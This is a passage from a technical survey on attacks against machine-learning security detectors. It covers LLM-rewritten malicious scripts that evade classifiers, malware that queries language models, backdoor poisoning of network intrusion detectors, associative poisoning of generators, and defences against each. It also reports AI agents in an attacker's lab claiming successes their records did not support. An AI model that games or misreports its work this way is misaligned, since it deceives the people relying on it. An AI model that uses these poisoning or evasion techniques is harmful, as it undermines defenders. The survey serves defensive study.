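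A language model can still break a script, for example by renaming a variable in one place but not in another. The behaviour tool is meant to catch such errors. It simulates several paths the script could take and lists the resulting actions, such as inserting content into the page, redirecting the visitor or running code assembled while the script runs. The rewritten script must produce the same actions and network activity as the original.

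This test does not prove equivalence, because the tool could miss a difference on a path it did not simulate. It is still much better evidence than the range rules and correlations used to check altered flow records. Unit 42 did not report how many versions the tool discarded, so it is unclear how often the language model broke the code.

Unit 42 compared the language model with obfuscator.io, a popular tool that disguises JavaScript by fixed rules, to judge how plausible the rewritten scripts look. Defenders can recognise the patterns those rules leave. Unit 42 applied similar changes with both methods and measured the entropy of the results, which is higher when the characters are harder to predict. The entropy of the language model's scripts was much closer to that of the originals. This makes them look more natural, but Unit 42 did not report how the two methods' detection rates compared.

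Unit 42 also did not report whether the rewritten scripts still evade detection after preprocessing. Before classifying a script, a defender could remove unused code, rejoin split strings and give every variable a standard name, which would undo several of the changes. A reimplemented function would be harder to restore.

### Results against the detectors

Unit 42 ran the search on a few hundred malicious scripts and changed the detector's verdict from malicious to harmless 88% of the time. It showed the intermediate scores for one script, from a phishing page that steals passwords. The last column of the table gives the odds, p / (1 − p), treating each score p as a probability.

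| Version of the script | Score | Odds that it is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99999976 | about 4 million to 1 |
| Unnecessary spaces removed | 0.998 | about 640 to 1 |
| Strings also split | about 0.91 | about 10 to 1 |
| Variables also renamed | 0.008 | about 1 to 130 |

Measured in odds, removing spaces had the largest effect, although Unit 42 described the first drop as very slight and renaming the variables seems to account for nearly all of the fall in probability. Removing spaces divided the odds by about 6,500, splitting strings by about 60 and renaming variables by about 1,300. None of these changes affects what the script does, so the detector's verdict depended heavily on the script's appearance.

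Unit 42 then uploaded the rewritten script to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many companies' security products. Thirteen of the products had flagged the original, but none flagged this version, even four days later. The rewriting therefore also evaded detectors that the search had never queried.

This was a single example. Unit 42 wrote that rewriting significantly reduced detections for its samples but published no average. VirusTotal's results also don't show whether a full security product on the victim's computer would have stopped the script once it ran.

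### Retraining on rewritten scripts

To improve the detector, Unit 42 collected real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and used the language model to create 10,000 rewritten versions. Unit 42 added these to the training data, retrained the detector and tested it on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later. The detection rate rose by 10%.

Unit 42 did not say whether the 10% gain was relative or absolute, or give the original detection rate. If the original detector caught 60% of the later scripts, a relative gain of 10% would raise that to 66%, and an absolute gain of 10 percentage points would raise it to 70%. In either case, the original detector must have missed at least 9% of the later scripts, because the improved rate cannot exceed 100%.

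Testing on later scripts makes sense because a deployed detector also has to handle malware that appeared after its training. Unit 42 suggests that the rewritten examples made the detector less sensitive to superficial changes. But it did not compare them with 10,000 examples made by an ordinary disguising tool, so the gain may not depend on using a language model. It also did not report how many harmless scripts the retrained detector flagged.

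Unit 42 did not publish results from running the search again on the retrained detector, so its test also does not show how well retraining protects against the attack itself. In Hu and Tan's equivalent test, MalGAN quickly defeated the retrained detector.

Palo Alto Networks sells the retrained detector as part of its web-filtering service, so Unit 42 has a commercial interest in the result. As real-world evidence, Unit 42 showed three phishing scripts that the detector caught in November 2024, before they had appeared on VirusTotal. They resembled older scripts with small modifications, which is consistent with the detector being better at detecting variants, but the examples do not establish that a language model wrote the scripts.

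### Malware that contacts a language model

An attacker can also build a language model into the attack, so that the code changes after it reaches the victim. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first malware families the group had found that use language models while running. Unit 42 later demonstrated the technique with a web page that had a model write new phishing code at each visit.

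PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in early June 2025, came closest to being a self-rewriting program. It queries Google's Gemini model for new code to evade antivirus software, and one version was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour. In the samples Google examined, however, its author had disabled the function that would have installed the updates. Google judged that the program was still in development and could not compromise a victim's device or network. Malware that depends on a company's model can stop changing when the company cuts off access, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX.

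APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware queries an openly available language model for commands that gather system information and copy documents, then runs them. These commands replace ones that the programmer would otherwise have written into the malware. PROMPTSTEAL does not search for a version of its code that would get past a detector.

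Google listed five malware families with new AI features and had observed three of them in real operations. The other two were experimental, including PROMPTFLUX, the only one of the five built to rewrite itself. Google's summary said that attackers were deploying AI-enabled malware that alters its behaviour while running. This is true of PROMPTSTEAL, but PROMPTFLUX had not yet been deployed. Some malware now also contains text aimed at AI systems that analyse it.

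Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) added a malware family called HONESTCUE, which requests source code from Gemini for its second stage. This stage downloads and runs another program. HONESTCUE compiles the code in memory, so it leaves no source or compiled file on disk for a scanner to examine. The main program stays the same. Google thought one person or a small group was probably testing the idea. It had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve AI capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

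Self-changing malware is much older than language models. Arete, a security company, dates the first examples to the early 1990s. Those programs typically changed their encryption or disguise, while a language model can also write new functions.

### Code written before the attack

Attackers can avoid depending on a model provider by generating the code in advance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian groups had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless filler written by a language model, much like the useless code in Unit 42's experiment. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

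The filler may confuse a scanner, but it can also make the malware easier to recognize. CANFAIL's source code, for example, contains comments describing certain blocks as unused. Google did not report how often either family escaped detection, so there is no figure from real attacks to compare with Unit 42's 88%.

In other cases, the program is new and unfamiliar even though the attacker was not trying to disguise it. Huntress's *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion in which the attacker logged in to a Windows server with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script that mapped the organisation's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, the attacker installed a legitimate file-transfer tool that criminals often use to steal data. *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the intrusion to 3 June and Huntress's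 report to 8 July 2026.

Huntress, a security company, inferred the script's origin from its contents. The title ended in "FULLY FIXED", which suggested that the attacker had repeatedly asked a chatbot to correct errors, and a placeholder remained where a real server's name belonged. The script also tried five methods of finding the network's main server and produced a polished web page summarising what it had collected.

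Antivirus programs often recognise a known file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. This method fails against a script written for one intrusion, because no defender has seen its hash. But the script in this attack still had to request the same information from the network as any other mapping tool. Huntress reconstructed the script from Windows logs and described the attack as favouring speed and aggression over stealth.

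Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a case much closer to Unit 42's experiment. An attacker had set up a laboratory to develop malware and test it against security products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. AI agents read published research on evasion, wrote and tested programs, and revised those that failed, while a human reviewed the work. The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. Sophos linked the activity to known ransomware and data theft operations.

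The agents reported many failures at first and success in almost every case after several revisions. Sophos found that the laboratory's records did not necessarily support this, and could not explain the discrepancy. An agent's statement that its program works is much weaker evidence than Unit 42's measurements, which used a detector's score and a separate behaviour check. Sophos discovered the operation because a machine holding some of the files appeared in a customer's account and triggered alerts.

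### How common AI-linked malware is

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much of this malware reaches real targets. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in data from its customers' computers. Only 12 (3%) had appeared there, and Unit 42's security software had raised alerts for all of them. Most of the rest were research code, samples that companies had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

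Eight of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers believe was partly written with a language model. (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text, but its list of samples includes eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.) Some of the others had a looser connection to AI, including one file that Unit 42 counted because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait.

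The 3% figure is a share of samples, not attacks. A single sample, a fake recipe application, appeared in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. The total of 405 also depends on what counts as AI-linked, since Unit 42 included even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Research code can also be hard to tell from criminal code. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts that the security company ESET initially mistook PromptLock, ransomware built by the university's researchers, for an active threat.

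A larger problem for judging rewritten malware is that Unit 42 searched for the exact hashes of the 405 files. If an attacker rewrites a script for each victim, every copy has a different hash, so a search for one copy will not find the others. A rewritten script that looks like human work might never enter the collection. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers use the method that Unit 42 tested in 2024.

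The data from customers' computers also cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they end before Google found HONESTCUE and a year before the intrusion that Huntress investigated. They come only from organisations that had installed Palo Alto Networks' software. There were also only 12 samples. If the software missed one in five such samples, it would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time, and more often if the eight related FunkSec versions tend to be caught or missed together.

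Unit 42 concluded that existing defences catch AI-linked malware because AI changes how attackers write code but not how the code behaves. This is consistent with its earlier experiment, in which the search discarded every script whose behaviour had changed. A detector that observes that same behaviour should therefore have the same evidence before and after rewriting. The 88% success rate applies to a detector that only reads the script. Such detectors still matter because they can block a phishing page before it opens, while a behavioural detector has to wait for the script to run or first run it in a test environment.

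Other companies' counts also depend on the kind of detection and on how they define AI involvement. When Arctic Wolf collected its AI-assisted malware samples, 39% were undetected by signature-based antivirus products. Without the equivalent figure for new malware written by people, it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The company could link only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware to known targeted attacks or attackers. Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. It found four more cases through other investigations, including the malware-testing laboratory.

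The newest evidence suggests that attackers still value speed over disguise. Markovic reports that in November 2026 Google found several groups using AI agents to carry out whole stages of an intrusion. These agents "trade stealth for velocity", in Google's words, and leave traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Google expects the agents to become stealthier as the underlying models improve.

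## Poisoned traffic that plants a backdoor in a detector

An attacker who plants a backdoor influences the detector's training once and can then disguise any malicious traffic with the same trigger. In contrast, Unit 42's search had to rewrite each script separately, and NIDSGAN altered each flow record separately. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, planted backdoors by poisoning at most 0.5% of the training data. They also used a generative model to make the poisoned traffic look ordinary, which made the poisoning harder to notice but less effective.

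### How outside traffic enters the training data

A company that trains a detector for its own network records its computers' activity to get examples of ordinary traffic. Anyone who controls one of those computers can add to the recording. Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls one or a few machines and uses them to make harmless connections in a chosen pattern. A detector trained on that recording can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless traffic. The attacker later adds the pattern to malicious traffic to get it past the detector.

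This is a clean-label attack, because the attacker cannot change any labels and does not need to. The poisoned traffic is harmless, and the company labels it correctly. The attacker must know which features the detector uses and have a small dataset similar to the company's. A participant in federated learning can attack more directly, since it sends changes to the model itself.

Retraining gives an attacker more chances to plant a backdoor. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, 2026) considers a detector that keeps learning after deployment and stores old examples in a replay buffer so that it does not forget them. If some of those examples are poisoned, the detector trains on them again in later rounds. The trigger is a pattern in the gaps between packets, which attackers can produce in live traffic by timing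 the packets they send.

Poisoned traffic that looks unusual puts the attack at risk, because an analyst who notices it can delete it before training and may also trace it to the computer the attacker controls.

### Turning important features into connections

Severi and colleagues worked with logs from Zeek, a widely used network monitoring program that writes one line per connection. Instead of single connections, their detectors classified summaries of all the connections that one internal computer made to one destination port in a time window, such as 30 seconds. The features include the number of connections using each protocol, the number of distinct outside addresses, and the sum, minimum and maximum of bytes, packets and durations.

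The attacker first looks for the features that most influence the detector's verdict. An attacker who can query the detector can use SHAP, a method from game theory that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Without query access, the attacker can train a decision tree on similar data and see which features best separate the classes. The decision tree worked well enough that the attack did not need queries.

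Next, the attacker picks a target value for each of these features. The attacker can add connections but cannot remove anyone else's, so Severi and colleagues chose high values, at the 95th percentile of each feature. Values chosen separately may contradict each other, as NIDSGAN's could, so the attacker searches the data for a real record close to the targets and uses the connections behind it as the trigger.

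Suppose the two most important features are the number of connections and the total bytes sent, with targets of 12 connections and 40,000 bytes. The closest real record has 11 connections and 38,500 bytes. Those 11 connections become the trigger, and their two totals are consistent with each other because a real computer produced them. If the attacker repeats them in a window that already has 2 connections and 5,000 bytes, the detector receives 13 connections and 43,500 bytes as input.

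### Triggers from a Bayesian network

The simplest way to hide the trigger is to shorten it. Severi and colleagues removed connections that did not affect the chosen features, such as connections to other ports, and searched for the shortest unbroken run of connections that still gave those features the required values. This leaves less traffic to notice, but the remaining traffic can still look unusual.

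Their second method keeps the values that the trigger needs and generates the other fields of each connection with a Bayesian network. This is a generative model that represents each field as a variable and uses arrows to show which variables depend directly on which others. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. The probability of a complete record is

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

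The network in the attack has nine variables: the protocol, the service, the connection's final state, the port at each end, and the packets and bytes sent in each direction.

A version with three variables shows why the arrows matter. Suppose the port depends on the protocol and the number of bytes depends on the port:

P(protocol, port, bytes) = P(protocol) × P(port | protocol) × P(bytes | port)

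In an invented training set, 80% of connections use TCP and 20% use UDP. Of the TCP connections, 75% go to port 443 (encrypted web traffic) and 25% to port 22 (remote login). All UDP connections go to port 53 (domain name lookups). The share of connections that transfer more than 1,000 bytes is 60% for port 443, 50% for port 22 and zero for port 53.

If the attacker drew each field independently, a large UDP connection to port 22 would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.46, or about 1.8%, although the data contain no such connection. Of the generated records, 32% would pair a protocol with a port that never occurs with it in the data. The Bayesian network gives that large UDP connection a probability of 0.2 × 0 × 0.5, or zero. The network can also fill in the remaining fields when one is fixed. If the trigger requires port 443, it always generates TCP connections and makes 60% of them large.

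A Bayesian network reproduces only the dependencies in its graph. If no path links packets to bytes, it could generate a connection with 20 packets and 10 bytes. The attacker also has to carry out the generated connections, but cannot directly set some fields, such as the number of bytes returned.

### Success rates and the cost of stealth

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on detectors for two botnets (networks of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely) and on classifiers that recognise applications such as chat and video. They used neural networks and gradient boosting, the tree-based method behind XGBoost. They counted an attack as successful only if an unpoisoned model would have classified the traffic correctly.

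*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports success rates for the full trigger against a gradient-boosting detector of the Neris botnet. The attack succeeded 50.70% of the time with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, 85.80% with 0.5% and 88.45% with 1%. Poisoning more than 1% did not raise the success rate further, and at 5% it was 79.90%.

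In a training set of 100,000 records, 0.1% is 100 records. With one record per 30-second window, one computer connecting to one port could produce them in 50 minutes.

The shortened trigger had a lower average success rate than the full one. The presentation of the 2023 paper describes the generated trigger as effective at different poisoning rates, while the 2024 paper attributes its limited success to a design that favours stealth. Against the neural network, the generated trigger often caused misclassification even without poisoned training data. In those cases it acted as an ordinary adversarial example, so its success is not evidence of a backdoor.

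The attacker gained some stealth in return. Severi and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between clean and poisoned connections and found that the generated connections stayed close to the original distribution. Isolation forests, which flag records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, were ineffective at finding the poison in feature space.

### Poisoning packets directly

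*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) moved the attack from connection logs to raw packets. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but cannot access the feature extractor, the program that computes them. The attacker inserts short bursts of extra packets into recordings of harmless traffic, which change the statistics that the victim's extractor computes. The attacker later adds the same bursts to attack traffic.

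PCAP-Backdoor creates packets by fixed rules rather than by learning a distribution, so it is not a generative model in the sense that a GAN or a Bayesian network is. Carelessly inserted packets can break the order of a TCP conversation or reuse a port, which causes Wireshark, a common tool for inspecting traffic, to display warnings. PCAP-Backdoor's rules address this practical problem, which feature-space attacks ignore. In Chathoth and Lee's example, Wireshark displayed no warnings for the inserted packets.

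The experiments used neural networks trained on the 115 features of Kitsune, an existing detector, with traffic recorded from a small industrial control system and from a network of nine household and other connected devices. By default, all the poisoned traffic came from one device. The table compares the backdoor with label flipping, in which the attacker relabels attacks as harmless and uses no trigger.

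| Network | Attack | Backdoor success with 2% of data poisoned, % | Labels flipped for 100% success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Modbus flooding | 98 | 60 |
| Industrial | TCP SYN flooding | 82 | 45 |
| Industrial | Man-in-the-middle | 78 | 40 |
| Industrial | ICMP flooding | 97 | 35 |
| Connected devices | Mirai botnet | 39 | 80 |
| Connected devices | Fuzzing | 92 | 15 |
| Connected devices | ARP | 98 | 40 |
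| Connected devices | Wiretapping | 95 | 35 |

The two percentages of altered data are not directly comparable, because label flipping was required to reach 100% success and the backdoor was not. Label flipping also has a different aim, which is to make the detector miss attacks without a trigger. Chathoth and Lee's main claim is that poisoning 1% of the data or less is enough, but these detailed results are for 2%.

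Mirai was the main exception, probably because its recording was small and each device contributed few packets. Sending the trigger packets closer together improved the result. Longer bursts also helped, as expected if the backdoor depends on how far the packets shift the statistics.

Their definition of success counts every triggered attack that the poisoned model misclassifies, including those a clean model would also miss, which *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* excludes. Some of the success may therefore come from the bursts themselves, as it did for the generated trigger against a neural network.

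Chathoth and Lee also tried to find the backdoor with activation clustering. This defence records the outputs of a network's last hidden layer for everything the network classifies as harmless, then divides these outputs into two clusters. If the network processes triggered attacks differently from ordinary traffic, the attacks should form their own cluster. Instead, they appeared in both clusters.

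The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and well separated, was 0.62 for two clusters, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four. The mixing within the two clusters is better evidence that the defence failed. The scores alone would not show this, because the triggered attacks could have formed one of three clusters.

### Generating poison faster

Attackers can also use generative models to save computing time. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) reports that an earlier GAN made poisoned samples more than 200 times faster than traditional gradient methods. The original paper, *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017), used images rather than traffic and aimed to ruin a classifier's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. The attacker knew the classifier's structure and every weight.

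The slow method starts with a wrongly labelled image and changes it to raise the classifier's error as much as possible. For each number in the image, it makes a small change, retrains the classifier a little and measures the error on a group of normal images. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset contains 3,072 numbers, so each round needs thousands of measurements.

Yang and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder to produce the poisoned image. The classifier under attack replaces the discriminator, and the attacker uses the classifier's error and gradients to update the autoencoder. Each round then needs only one update of the classifier.

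| Images | Normal images per measurement | Slow method, seconds | Generator, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 3,447.8 | 14.40 | 239× |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 259.6 | 12.56 | 21× |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 | 345.85 | 3.88 | 89× |
| MNIST | 10 | 4.18 | 3.84 | 1.09× |

The survey's figure is thus the best case, and in the worst case the generator saved almost no time. The speed advantage would probably shrink for flow records, which have perhaps 80 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. With 1,000 images per measurement, the generator reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.20% to 20.74%, nearly as much as the slow method, which reduced it to 20.51%. On MNIST, the generator did less damage, reducing accuracy to 16.59%, while the slow method reduced it to 8.84%.

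Yang and colleagues also proposed a defence that counts training examples with unusually large errors and then checks whether the model's accuracy has fallen. The accuracy check would miss a successful backdoor, because such a backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary data.

### Filtering the training data

The method in the 2024 paper on mitigation relies on the attacker's need to use important features. A decision tree selects the four most important of about 1,100 features, and a clustering algorithm uses the values of those four to group the records labelled harmless. Poisoned records have similar trigger values, so they tend to fall together into small clusters.

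The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it and the known attacks. The model then scores the remaining clusters, and the defender adds the 5% that the model predicts best to the training set, retrains the model and repeats. Clusters containing poison tend to remain until last, because a model trained on clean data is poor at predicting a harmless label for traffic with attack-like features. The process stops when 80% of the clusters are in the training set.

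Severi and colleagues tried discarding the rest (filtering) and, separately, keeping them but replacing their most important features with values from clean records (patching). The table shows the results for the full trigger against the gradient-boosting detector.

| Data poisoned, % | Attack success, undefended, % | After filtering, % | After patching, % | F1 score after filtering, % | F1 score after patching, % |
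|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 85.93 | 90.61 |
| 0.5 | 85.80 | 6.45 | 10.95 | 94.84 | 93.19 |
| 1 | 88.45 | 0.15 | 9.75 | 95.43 | 93.37 |
| 2 | 85.75 | 0.00 | 9.30 | 87.13 | 92.64 |
| 5 | 79.90 | 0.00 | 10.95 | 96.50 | 95.27 |

Both methods worked well on this traffic, though filtering sometimes made the detector noticeably worse at its ordinary task. Filtering discards a fifth of the clusters no matter how little of the data is poisoned, so a company with clean data would still lose examples. Patching is less dependable elsewhere. On a malware detector with 2% of its data poisoned, it increased the attack's success rate from 59.42% to 68.18%.

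A larger share of the poison from the Bayesian network got through the filter, but Severi and colleagues considered this less serious because that attack succeeds less often. They treated the generated trigger's effect on the neural network as outside the defence's scope, since cleaning the training data cannot stop a trigger that works without poisoning. An attacker who knew about the filter could mix important and unimportant features in the trigger to avoid forming a recognisable cluster, though the attack would then succeed somewhat less often.

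Unlike many older defences, this one does not require data that the company already knows to be clean. Selective Amnesia, one of those older defences, makes a neural network forget what it has learned and then retrains it on trusted data. When the trusted data equalled 5% of the training data, it reduced the attack's success rate only from about 65% to 30%.

### Removing a backdoor from a trained network

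A company that obtained its detector from someone else may be unable to clean the training data, in which case it has to repair the model. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, compare a suspect network with one trained on a small trusted dataset. They change one feature at a time and look for features that affect the two networks very differently. They then remove the suspect network's neurons that respond most to the suspected trigger and train it briefly on clean data.

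These backdoors needed very little poisoned data, but the attacker edited flow records directly and did not have to produce traffic. The results for brute-force attacks were as follows.

| Data poisoned, % | Attack success before repair, % | After repair, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28 | 3 |
| 0.002 | 79 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 26 |
| 0.010 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.050 | 100 | 1 |

The paper's headline poisoning rate is 0.001%, or one record in 100,000, but in this test the attack needed 0.005% to succeed every time. The repair left a substantial backdoor only at that higher rate. The search for the trigger was good but not perfect. In one test, it ranked the poisoned feature second, behind an untouched one.

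Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, need neither trusted data nor retraining. Their method uses a property of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. For any one record, the units that output zero have no effect, and the connections through the others form the active paths. Along these paths the network is just a linear formula, so each feature's contribution to the result is

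φⱼ = βⱼ × xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j and βⱼ is its slope in the formula for that record. Høyheim and colleagues calculate these contributions for all records that the detector labels harmless, then use them to cluster the records. Unlike activation clustering, which uses only the last hidden layer, this method also shows which features distinguish a cluster. An analyst then checks whether those features have suspicious values.

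To remove the backdoor, the program compares the paths often used by triggered records with those often used by ordinary records. It then zeroes the weights that connect the trigger features to the first hidden layer along the backdoor's paths, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The test used simulated attacks on a small company's network. The trigger used the time-to-live, a number in each packet. The sender can choose its starting value, and every router lowers it by one. The highest value in a normal connection was between 62 and 64, and the trigger raised it to 66. A second version also set the lowest value to 61. Høyheim and colleagues put the trigger in 1% of the data. Half of that 1% was malicious traffic, which they relabelled as harmless.

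| Trigger | Attacks detected before removal: no trigger, % | With trigger, % | After removal: no trigger, % | With trigger, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.34 | 5.19 | 90.91 | 90.91 |
| Two features | 90.91 | 0.00 | 90.91 | 90.48 |

The repair restored detection almost completely, and accuracy on harmless traffic without the trigger did not fall. In the one-feature test, all 3,233 records in the suspicious cluster had a value of 66, while the main cluster contained only three records with that value.

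The method needs data in which the trigger appears often enough, so it may not help a company that downloads a finished model without its training data. It also requires ReLU or similar units, which rules out the gradient-boosting detectors in the 2023 attack. It cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental quirk of the data, so an analyst has to judge the result. Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves and used only one dataset.

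They did not test generated triggers. A time-to-live of 66 stands out because no normal connection in the dataset has it, whereas the 2023 attack chose values that also occur in ordinary traffic. The Bayesian network mainly varies the fields around the trigger, so the important features might still make similar contributions in every poisoned record and form a cluster. Even then, an analyst would find it harder to recognise the features' values as suspicious.

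## Synthetic data from a poisoned or backdoored generator

An attacker can also corrupt the generator that an organisation relies on for synthetic data. The corruption then affects any classifier trained on the data and any statistics calculated from them, and the people using the data often lack access to the real records that would reveal it.

Researchers have tested most of these attacks on images, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of data. Only the experiments with language models and with dishonest insiders used tabular data, and none used network traffic.

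### How associative poisoning works

Associative poisoning changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter the training data but does not know or control the model or its training. The attacker might, for example, publish an altered dataset for others to use.

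Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records. Half the patients are women, half have a certain diagnosis, and the two features are independent. The attacker adds the diagnosis to 100 women's records and removes it from 100 men's.

| Patients | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Women without it | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Men with the diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.15 |
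| Men without it | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The records still contain 500 women and 500 diagnoses, but a woman's chance of having the diagnosis has risen from 50% to 70%, and a man's has fallen to 30%. A generator that learns from these records will produce synthetic patients with the same false pattern, and a researcher who studies the synthetic data may conclude that the disease mainly affects women.

In general, let p₁₁ be the share of records with both features, p₀₀ the share with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares with only the first or only the second. The attack adds ε to p₁₁ and p₀₀ and subtracts ε from p₁₀ and p₀₁. The first feature's frequency is p₁₁ + p₁₀, so the two changes cancel out, and the same is true of the second feature. If the frequencies are f and g, the correlation between the features is

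(p₁₁ × p₀₀ − p₁₀ × p₀₁) / √(f × (1 − f) × g × (1 − g))

In the hospital's original data this is 0. After the attack it is (0.35² − 0.15²) / 0.25 = 0.4.

The attack can also hide a real association, because setting ε to p₁₀ × p₀₁ − p₁₁ × p₀₀ makes any two yes-or-no features independent. For the altered hospital records, this gives ε = −0.1, which restores the original shares.

The attacker has to change a fraction 2ε of the records, which is 20% in this example. A correlation of 0.1 between two such features would require changing only 5%.

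For quantities such as age or dose, the attacker swaps values between records. If one patient is 70 and takes 10 milligrams of a drug, and another is 30 and takes 50, exchanging their doses strengthens the link between age and dose without changing either column's average or spread. Statisticians have long used a similar operation, called data swapping, to protect privacy. In their survey *Synthetic Tabular Data*, Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) note that data swapping preserves each column's distribution but may not preserve correlations, which the attacker changes deliberately.

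### Results on faces and food

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators, a GAN and a diffusion model. They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and Recipe1M, a dataset of food photographs labelled with ingredients. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained ten generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data, then used classifiers to identify the features in the generated images. The table gives the average correlation between the two features.

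| Features | Generator | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Slightly open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

The correlation rose by a statistically significant amount in all six cases, although the increase for olive oil and eggs was tiny. The diffusion model picked up less of the false association than the GAN. Mohus and colleagues could not test the diffusion model on food because its training was unstable.

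It is unclear how much of the data they poisoned in these tests. Their worked example for cheekbones and sex replaces 58% of the training images. But they took the replacements from a held-out fifth of the dataset, and put the realistic limit at 20% of the whole dataset. In a separate test with the GAN, they varied the share of the data the attacker controlled. The effect on the open-mouth and lipstick pair was significant at 10% and above but not at 5%.

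The attack on quantities was much less successful. Mohus and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken the correlations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image. Only one of six attempts on the GAN had a significant effect, and an attempt to strengthen a correlation in the diffusion model weakened it.

The attack is also meant to leave the frequency of each feature unchanged in the generated images. Mohus and colleagues found no significant differences in the frequencies of the yes-or-no features, but this is weak evidence because their generators varied so much. High cheekbones appear in 45% of the training faces, but their share in the output of 20 GANs (ten clean and ten poisoned) ranged from 6% to 51%. Comparing ten such noisy values with ten others would reveal only a large change. The proof that frequencies stay the same applies to the training data, and a generator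 may not reproduce those frequencies accurately even without an attack.

Mohus and colleagues describe the image quality of clean and poisoned generators as nearly identical, but their detailed results show a significant difference in three of the six comparisons. The poisoned generators produced worse images in both GAN tests on faces and better images in the one with vanilla extract and baking soda. A victim would probably not notice either way, because they would have no clean generator for comparison.

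### Why existing defences miss it

Many defences against poisoning look for unusual records, but a record of a woman with the diagnosis is not unusual, because the hospital already had 250 of them. Other defences look for a trigger or for neurons that respond to one, but associative poisoning has no trigger and spreads its effect over many ordinary records. A check of each column's frequencies will find nothing because the attack preserves them.

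Mohus and colleagues propose measuring the association between every pair of labelled features and flagging the most extreme pairs. The defender would then make each flagged pair independent by resampling or relabelling records. They did not test this defence, and they acknowledge that it would also destroy real associations, some of which may be stronger than the false one.

They consider it unrealistic for a victim to track how often all pairs of features occur together, because of the computation required. This seems too pessimistic for tables. A table with 80 columns has 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. The objection is stronger for images, where the attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled. For tables, the harder problem is knowing which correlations should be there, which requires trusted data or an expert.

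Mohus and colleagues left tables for future work. Some table generators might be particularly exposed because they deliberately preserve strong associations. Cormode and colleagues describe one, MST, that measures the mutual information between every two columns (how much one column reveals about the other) and builds its model around the strongest links. An attacker who strengthens a false link could make such a generator more likely to include it. Adding noise for differential privacy would not solve this, because the guarantee limits the influence of one person's record and the attacker may control a tenth of the records.

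### Biased examples in a language model's prompt

A language model can generate a table from a few dozen example rows in its prompt. It imitates the patterns in those rows without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. If several people contribute the rows, a dishonest contributor can influence the whole synthetic dataset.

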